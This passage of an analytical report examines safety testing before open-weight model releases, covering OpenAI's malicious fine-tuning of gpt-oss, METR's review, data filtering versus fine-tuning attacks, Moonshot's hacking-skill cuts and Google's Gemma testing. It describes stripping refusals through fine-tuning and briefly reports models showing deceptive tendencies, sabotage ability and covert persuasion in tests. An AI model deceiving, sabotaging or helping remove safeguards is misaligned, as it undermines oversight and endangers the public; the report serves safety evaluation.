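where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for the tendency of a model to fail the same way each time. With an invented p of 5% and fully independent attempts (α = 1), a model needs about 27 attempts to reach 75%. If α is 0.5, it needs about 730. Fitting the curve to gpt-oss gave 367 attempts for 75% on the professional challenges. That many failures might alert the owner of a live system, but they would cost an attacker little when searching a private copy of some open-source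 code for flaws.

### The marginal-risk argument

A model below the High threshold can still give an attacker some help, so OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the risk gpt-oss would add beyond that of models already available. If an attacker can already get the same help from a Chinese open model, withholding gpt-oss does little to stop them. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

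OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, none of which they retrained. At least one of these models still came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most biology tests, and they would probably have improved with the same retraining, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was significantly better even before retraining. The researchers accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

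Test scores also leave out how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, which Wallace and colleagues mention among the factors they did not measure. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger, so an attacker with modest equipment might gain more from gpt-oss than the scores indicate.

The comparison also changed while OpenAI was making it. At first the company compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which it beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, too late for SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up that they were competitive with the retrained model. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss would have been weaker if it had decided a little earlier, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

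The main trouble with relying on marginal risk is that small increases add up. Let B₀ be the ability of the best open model today and Bₖ the ability of the best one after k more releases. Release k adds Bₖ − Bₖ₋₁, and n releases together add Bₙ − B₀, which has no upper limit. In a made-up example, the best open model scores 40 on a test, serious danger begins at 60, and each release adds 3 points. The seventh release takes the score to 61, even though each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

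Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI had an absolute limit for gpt-oss, the High threshold, and that limit will matter more as open models improve. Open models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If that gap held, open models would have caught up with ChatGPT agent by the middle of 2026. A developer could then correctly argue that, by the marginal measure, publishing one more model at the High level adds almost no risk.

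OpenAI has slightly shifted the emphasis of its account. In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the researchers wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that they believe the net new harm is limited.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on the closed model o4-mini. The reviewers also had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI then took their comments into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments.

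OpenAI accepted only suggestions for drawing out dangerous abilities more fully or for adding tests. The suggestions had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Under these rules, a reviewer who thought the experiments needed three more months could not have recommended that.

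METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. Some clearly improved the study. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The company also added the training exercises on faulty laboratory procedures after METR asked for data closer to what ProtocolQA measures.

METR reads OpenAI's model card as saying that OpenAI incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8, including 5 of the 6 urgent ones. METR regards the sixth urgent recommendation as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI took up 5 of METR's 7 suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only 2 of its 6 for further tests.

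The card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's, because subtracting METR's share leaves the other reviewers with 5 recommendations in total but 6 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or the reviewers may have disagreed about which were urgent.

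OpenAI only partly addressed METR's most important request, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot verify that gpt-oss scored below High, although they can check that it scored below o3 on most tests.

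METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published study and the earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The reference was in METR's discussion of the threshold criteria, the subject where it was least satisfied.

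### Delay, prize money and closed models

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025, citing safety only the second time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, first delayed the planned June release because of an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he announced another delay to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that published weights "can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

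OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The delay roughly matches the 14 business days allowed for carrying out the reviewers' suggestions, though METR doesn't connect the two in its account. The delay was a real disadvantage for a company under pressure from Chinese open models, and OpenAI explicitly linked it to being unable to take the model back after release.

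OpenAI has also held back a closed model over safety. In September 2026 it called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Safety delays therefore aren't limited to open releases, even if irreversibility was the stated reason for delaying gpt-oss.

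On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming contest for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with $500,000 in prizes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and ten winners would each receive $50,000, according to rules reported by Turkmenportal. Holistic AI, one of the winners, says more than 600 teams took part. The contest got OpenAI a lot of outside testing for little money. But the findings came too late to affect the release and could not fix copies people had already downloaded, so they were mainly useful for later models and for businesses building on this one.

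The prize fund is the only exact sum given for this work. Wallace and colleagues give a seven-figure budget for a hypothetical attacker, but they do not give one for their own experiments.

OpenAI also does some of this work for its closed models. It makes versions of them that do not refuse, and had recently done so for ChatGPT agent. It ran the full method on o4-mini before gpt-oss, apparently as a trial, since METR received the results as preliminary. The steps clearly added because gpt-oss was open were retraining gpt-oss itself, comparing it systematically with other open models, and having outsiders review the method.

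There is a case for routinely running such tests on closed models too, because many developers sell access to fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which as few as ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, weakened the refusals of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same attack worked on Meta's open Llama 2. The argument is sound but limited, because a developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and delete the altered model, whereas it can do neither when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

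### Stronger attackers and later methods

OpenAI's "worst case" estimate may be too low, because a better team, or the same team with more time, might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings. Their datasets were small, the cybersecurity set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. They also did not try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI's filters had removed.

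The study did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes its own version. The start-up may have better biological data than OpenAI does.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to a model's developer. They point out that a strong group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Because one such group can change the risk for everyone, OpenAI was right to simulate a strong attacker. It also matters who could spend more than OpenAI's seven-figure budget, even though few groups could.

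The published weights stay the same while training methods improve. OpenAI's tests used the techniques of mid-2025, when the company judged its best models well below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Astra is a different model, so this doesn't show that anyone could raise gpt-oss to the same level. But many of gpt-oss's failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which are general weaknesses that better training or surrounding software might reduce. Training it on solutions from a precursor of o3 did not help in 2025, but an attacker today could use solutions from a far stronger model.

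The study also doesn't measure what gpt-oss might reveal about OpenAI's closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe because their developers monitor how they are used. gpt-oss shares training techniques with o3, so this concern could apply to it.

### The method after gpt-oss

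Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, now call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They would also test other ways of altering a model, including compressing it, merging it with another model, and editing its weights directly. They want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, whereas METR started from documents and transcripts. These are recommendations rather than a record of what developers do, but they deserve some attention because Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models.

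Another way to use the time before publication is to release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The company gave the model first to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged access lets a developer see how people use a model while the developer can still withhold the weights. It doesn't show what an attacker could do by retraining them, so it complements malicious fine-tuning rather than replacing it.

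Researchers have applied similar reasoning to models trained on biological sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) bases its tests on an attacker who can fine-tune such a model on public data or examine its internal workings. These models pose different dangers from chatbots, but testing them only as released would be incomplete for the same reason.

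Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without filters, and Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's rating from Muse Spark's. Neither approach shows how a model behaves after malicious fine-tuning. Testing for this would matter more with Muse Spark Open, because it has no obviously stronger parent model whose rating could substitute for a test.

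## Removing dangerous knowledge before weights are published

Malicious fine-tuning shows a developer how dangerous its open model could become, but it doesn't make the model safer. Refusal training doesn't help much either, because it mostly changes how a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites research showing that refusals are shallow, because they depend heavily on the first few fragments of an answer and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a pilot test in which open models with their refusals removed had almost no guardrails left.

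Developers of open models have therefore looked for protection that survives retraining. They can keep dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learns it, or train the model in a way that makes later fine-tuning less effective.

### How the two approaches work

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on biology. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text).

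Their filter has two stages. They first had a language model list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, were kept without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it scored as likely to be dangerous. It was trained on about 198,000 documents, some of them labelled by experts.

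For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. In the last part of training, which has more scientific text, this removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% when they used the classifier. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged, which gives an idea of how much harmless biology the strict filter removes.

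The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which is applied to a finished model. The training pushes the model's internal activity away from its original pattern on dangerous text while preserving it on harmless text. This is meant to scramble the model's dangerous knowledge. A variant also disturbs the internal activity during training to bring out unwanted answers, so that the model learns to resist giving them. A related method, TAR, instead alters the weights during training, as an attacker would. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out because it takes a lot of computing and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

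### What the filter withstood

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions about topics close to harmful ones. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version without multiple-choice clues. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than the others, while earlier protections added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. Businesses often do this kind of fine-tuning, so a safeguard that it destroys isn't much use in an open model.

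Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost little. They expect the data to be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That expense would deter many people, but not the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

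Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, so it makes sense to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is only partly reassuring, because browsing considerably raised the retrained gpt-oss's biology scores.

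Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. The researchers tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, but a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes almost anywhere.

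### Stronger and contrary results in 2026

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the documents that a filter removes. They pretrained models on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This adds about 2% to the number of training steps. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

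| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, protection lasted about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression did only slightly more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject it was meant to retain. Relative to an unfiltered model, the error on biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44 with filtering alone, while the error on medical questions rose by 4.09 and 1.27, respectively.

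The absolute amounts are small, though. Two million tokens is less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, and filtering alone failed after about a novel's worth of text. The two studies also tested recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, a skill it may relearn long before it can answer hard questions. A developer's claim that its filter withstands a given number of tokens of fine-tuning therefore means little unless the developer also explains how it tested recovery.

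*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the *Deep Ignorance* result. A model's weights can be changed so that it gives identical answers but responds differently to fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues changed the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in this way, with little computation, and trained it on some of the WMDP-Bio questions. It then answered those questions about as well as the unfiltered model did after the same training (69.3% against 68.9%). They could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. They also gave a mathematical example in which a model with no information about a task learns it in one step.

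In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the converted filtered model reached 54.0% on questions held back from training, and the unfiltered one reached 60.0%. Some of the gap seems to have remained, although three runs of each are too few to be sure, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. Their attack also used test questions rather than scientific papers, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10,000 steps. Still, it shows that an attack that fails against one form of a model may work against another, and a developer would be unwise to treat a filter as a guarantee without testing several forms.

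Other recent work is more favourable to filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at viral proteins without harming their predictions for other proteins, and that the effect grew with model size. Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences for open models. They add that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities, and that this is a particular problem for hacking.

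### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had helped British and US government testers with offensive cyber work without objection.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot's model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training, though Moonshot had not intended this. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

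Moonshot then tested the released model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points gained since K3, or about a sixth.

The effect was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming, patience and planning, the same areas where gpt-oss fell short. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so whatever K3 had already learned was still there. The 81% is for the model as released. Someone could fine-tune it on exploit tasks to restore more of the ability, and they might not need many tasks because so much of the ability is intact.

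The cuts look more worthwhile when judged by marginal risk. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so the cuts moved Kimi from above an existing open model to below it. Moonshot may also have been motivated by export controls that China had proposed a week earlier on AI tools for generating malware and finding security flaws.

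### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, the start-up led by Mira Murati, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, along with a smaller version. It tested both models on dangerous subjects, on general misuse, and on a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages. It gave four outside organisations early access: Scale AI to test for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage. It also ran a fine-tuning study, drawing on OpenAI's work, to find the worst case.

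Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether making the model easy to customise might make a dangerous ability more usable, a factor OpenAI had not measured for gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines is interested in separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence, but it calls this an open research question. A model that reasons well might work out what a filter removed, and there may be no clear line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's training also used some data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. A developer that filters web pages has to filter this kind of data too, because it may contain the facts that were removed.

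Until there is a better answer, Thinking Machines favours widening access in stages, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It would add a stage in which people fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still monitor them and cut off their access. It would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported it. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the added stage because it sells such a fine-tuning service, Tinker, but its reasoning is still sound. The company has not yet decided what evidence should be required to move a model from one stage to the next.

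### Cost, and which models get the work

Filtering takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the compute used to train a model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $5,800 at $2 an hour. The share should fall for bigger models because training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, while filtering compute depends only on *D*. With the same text and ten times the parameters, the classifier's share would be about 0.08%.

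The staff time needed to design and check the filter probably costs more. The loss in usefulness is harder to estimate. A strict filter deletes virology that a vaccine researcher may want. But Moonshot's cuts can't have hurt ordinary programming much, because K3.1 Pro still beat GPT-6 Astra on a coding test, 65.7% to 58.2%.

Filtering costs the most when a developer wants to filter the training data for only its open model. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so an open model that would otherwise share its base with a closed one would need its own pretraining run. This may help explain why Meta chose extra safety post-training for Muse Spark Open, the open version of a model it already had. Post-training costs far less than a second pretraining run, though its effects are less durable.

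Developers seem to filter training data for closed models as well as open ones. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters it had first built for the closed GPT-4o. By 2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering their pretraining data, and Anthropic did so in its report on the closed Claude 4 models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked.

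Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have backed an open letter in favour of open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, while Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Supporting open weights doesn't commit a company to removing dangerous knowledge before publishing them.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a closed model can make sense too, since the filters on a developer's servers sometimes miss things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave sensitive biology out of a closed model and let only trusted users connect it to a database that supplies the missing facts. This would suit biology because few customers need the dangerous knowledge. But security firms will pay for a model that finds flaws, and a developer can vet them before giving them access, so it has more commercial reason to remove hacking skills only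 from its open models. Moonshot doesn't appear to have done this, since the model it publishes and the one it sells access to are both called K3.1 Pro.

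## How Google tests Gemma and Gemini before release

Google has published much less about dangerous abilities in Gemma than in Gemini. For Gemma 4, it has described tests of whether the models produce harmful content. For Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, it has also published tests of weapons knowledge, hacking, manipulation, AI research and deception, some of them run by outside groups. Gemma 4 draws on research from the Gemini 3 generation, but it is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. That is a good reason for lighter testing, though it doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

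### Content-safety tests on Gemma 4

Google DeepMind used automated tests and human evaluation to check Gemma 4 for harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. For Gemma 3, the previous generation, Google sent the models many synthetic hostile requests and had people label which answers broke its policies. The Gemma 4 tests probably work similarly.

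Google reports that Gemma 4 showed "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category, with "minimal" policy violations at every size and few unjustified refusals. It doesn't give a violation rate, so a reader can't tell whether violations fell from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Google also gave no number for Gemma 3, describing its violation rate only as low.

Google used to report more specific safety results, so people outside the company could see when a model did slightly worse on a test, which they can't do for Gemma 4. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives scores on public safety benchmarks. Average toxicity on the RealToxicity test rose from 8.04 for the larger Gemma 1.1 model to 8.84 for the largest Gemma 2 model.

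Google's published safety results cover text and images, and all were obtained with safety filters off. Three of the five model sizes also accept audio, but Google gives no safety results for spoken requests. The list of harms is also shorter than the one for Gemma 3, which included revealing personal information and giving medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google may still test for these, since it presents the newer list as examples.

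### Dangerous-ability tests on Gemini 3 Pro

Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards. Below each level is an alert threshold, meant to warn Google before a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results in four main areas and one exploratory area.

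| Area | Google's own tests | Outside testers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate answers, but too little detail or novelty to help much | In chemistry and biology, saved time for trained users; little or negative help for others | Below alert threshold |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 realistic attacks | Faster than people on some tasks; weaker on hard ones | Above alert threshold, below critical level |
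| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards, but no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts | Below alert threshold |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some tasks | Better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent | Well below alert threshold |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational-awareness tests; 1 of 4 stealth tests | Substantial tendency to deceive in limited circumstances | Below critical level |

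Some of this work is expensive. The manipulation study had 610 participants, and experts designed weapons scenarios and tried to get more help from the model than an internet search would give. Google also considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical biology work. Google doesn't name the other outside testers, so it is hard to judge how independent or experienced they were.

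The hacking tests were mostly automated. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model used unintended shortcuts in two of its 11 successes, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges without the shortcuts.

Although Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level, Google added safeguards against requests for help with weapons or hacking as a precaution. These safeguards may include filters on requests, safety training, and screening of what goes into the model. Internal and external red teams look for ways around the safeguards.

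### Which processes Gemma shares with Gemini

Google says in its launch post and on its product page that Gemma 4 goes through "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. These protocols don't include tests such as asking a model for help with a weapon.

The model card and the technical report instead refer to "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. This is a much stronger claim if it includes the tests in the table above. But in the card, Google DeepMind then describes only the content-safety tests, so the phrase most likely means that Gemma and Gemini go through the same content-safety tests.

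Google may also have run dangerous-ability tests on Gemma 4 without publishing the results. In the technical report, Google DeepMind says it upheld the commitments in its safety framework while balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing". But this doesn't show that it ran the framework's tests, because the framework may not have required them for Gemma.

### Whether Google's safety framework covers Gemma

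Gemma 4 31B came out on 2 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, then in its September 2025 version, addressed severe risks from "frontier AI models". Gemma 4 led its size class among open models, but it was not one of Google's most capable models.

Google replaced that version 15 days later. The scope section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also focuses on frontier models and doesn't mention Gemma or open models. It requires a full assessment of dangerous abilities before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For models "not on the frontier", Google may do a lighter check to decide whether they need the full assessment. This check can draw on a model's origin, size and benchmark scores, so Google could clear a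 Gemma model without asking it any questions about weapons.

The framework addresses open release in one place. A model that reaches a critical level normally needs strong protection against theft of its weights, but Google can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Some exception like this is unavoidable, since published weights can't be kept secret. But the framework's exception doesn't require any extra test, such as the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

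Google would still have to judge the remaining risk of misuse acceptable before releasing such a model. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google can take that into account and would probably regard the added risk as low. This is the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version of the framework an improvement but notes that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

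### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4

In its first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), Google acknowledged that releasing the weights was irreversible and that the harms of open models were not yet well defined. Its published testing became narrower with each generation after Gemma 2.

| Test | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Low | Low | No published result |
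| Hacking | 34 of 76 easier challenges; 1 of 13 harder ones | No published result | No published result |
| Copying itself and acquiring resources | 22 of 45 intermediate steps; no complete task | No published result | No published result |
| Persuasion | Several studies with human participants | No published result | No published result |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | No published result | No published result | No published result |

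In one persuasion study in *Gemma 2*, the model had a secret goal, such as getting a participant to click a suspicious link. It persuaded 34% of participants to do so, compared with 36% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another study, participants could donate part of a £20 bonus to charity, and talking to the model made no significant difference to how much they gave.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains why Google switched to a "streamlined" set of tests for Gemma 3. Google accepted that irreversible releases need rigorous risk assessment, but reasoned that thorough testing of a stronger model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one. It therefore reserved deeper tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. It also expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk, because larger and more powerful open models were already available.

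Google ran one set of tests for dangerous abilities on Gemma 3. Because the models had improved at science and mathematics, Google gave them multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and tested their knowledge of chemical hazards separately. It rated their knowledge as low. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) described these as tests of the potential for misuse in creating harmful substances and reported a low level of risk. That conclusion is fairly broad, because tests of knowledge show little about whether a model could guide someone through practical work.

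By the same reasoning, Gemma 4 needed these tests more than Gemma 3 did. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, up from 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B, and that its competitive programming rating was 2150, up from 110. Part of the increase comes from a new mode that lets Gemma 4 reason before answering, but attackers can use that mode too. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, made for phones, scored 43.4% on the science questions. That is about the same as Gemma 3 27B, whose progress had prompted Google to test for weapons knowledge a year earlier.

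### Gemma models released since April

In June, Google followed the first four sizes of Gemma 4 with a 12-billion-parameter model. Google trained it from scratch with a design that feeds images and sound directly into the language model, so the content-safety results for the earlier sizes couldn't be assumed to apply to it. The current model card includes it among the sizes with minimal violations.

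Chatbot safety tests are often a poor fit for Google's more specialised models. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) introduced a model in October that turns inputs such as text and images into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The model doesn't write answers, so tests of whether it refuses harmful requests don't apply.

CellGemma, from December, doesn't converse either. It predicts how cells respond to drugs, immune-signalling proteins and gene edits, and Razzaq reports that Google trained it on more than 564 million cell states. A useful test would measure whether its predictions could help someone find a harmful compound, including after fine-tuning on toxicity data, since a hate-speech test would reveal nothing about its risks.

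Two days later, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presented another model, for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Bad medical advice is probably a more pressing danger for this model than weapons.

### Weaker models or less profitable ones

The best argument for testing Gemma 4 lightly is that Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, stayed below every critical level. Google defines those levels by what a model could do without safeguards, so the argument doesn't depend on filters that Gemma lacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 realistic cyberattacks, so Gemma 4 is unlikely to complete any.

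Retraining weakens this argument, though more in biology than in hacking. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking barely worked, so a retrained Gemma 4 probably wouldn't overtake Gemini 3 Pro at hacking. But OpenAI got large gains in biology from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. If refusals lowered Gemini's results in Google's weapons tests, those results would understate what an attacker could get from a Gemma model that no longer refuses. According to the *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report, that earlier generation already had accurate and detailed technical abilities that might lower some barriers for attackers with few resources, although Google judged them to be below the critical level.

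An open model might be tested less because it is weaker, not because it is open, so it helps to compare open and closed models of similar ability. Google published such a comparison in 2024. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, solved 34 of the 76 easier hacking challenges, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a closed model, solved 28. On the self-copying tasks, Gemma completed 22 of the 45 steps and Gemini completed 16. Google ran the same tests on both, so at that point an open model wasn't getting less of this testing than a closed model of similar ability.

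This had changed by 2025. Google built Gemma 3 from the same research as Gemini 2.0. It ran its newer hacking challenges on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the lighter closed model of that generation, but has published no hacking results for Gemma 3. It then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 attempts at each challenge, twice as many as it gave the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's stated reason for testing Gemma 3 less was that it had already tested stronger models, but it evidently didn't think that testing Pro made it unnecessary to test Flash.

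No closed model exactly matches Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is clearly better at office work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to an older generation. The Flash comparison also doesn't establish that Google left Gemma untested. Google mentions the number of attempts only in a methodological appendix to the Gemini 3 Pro report, so it may have tested Gemma models too and had no occasion to mention it. Still, on the published evidence, Google has run hacking tests on closed models weaker than its flagship.

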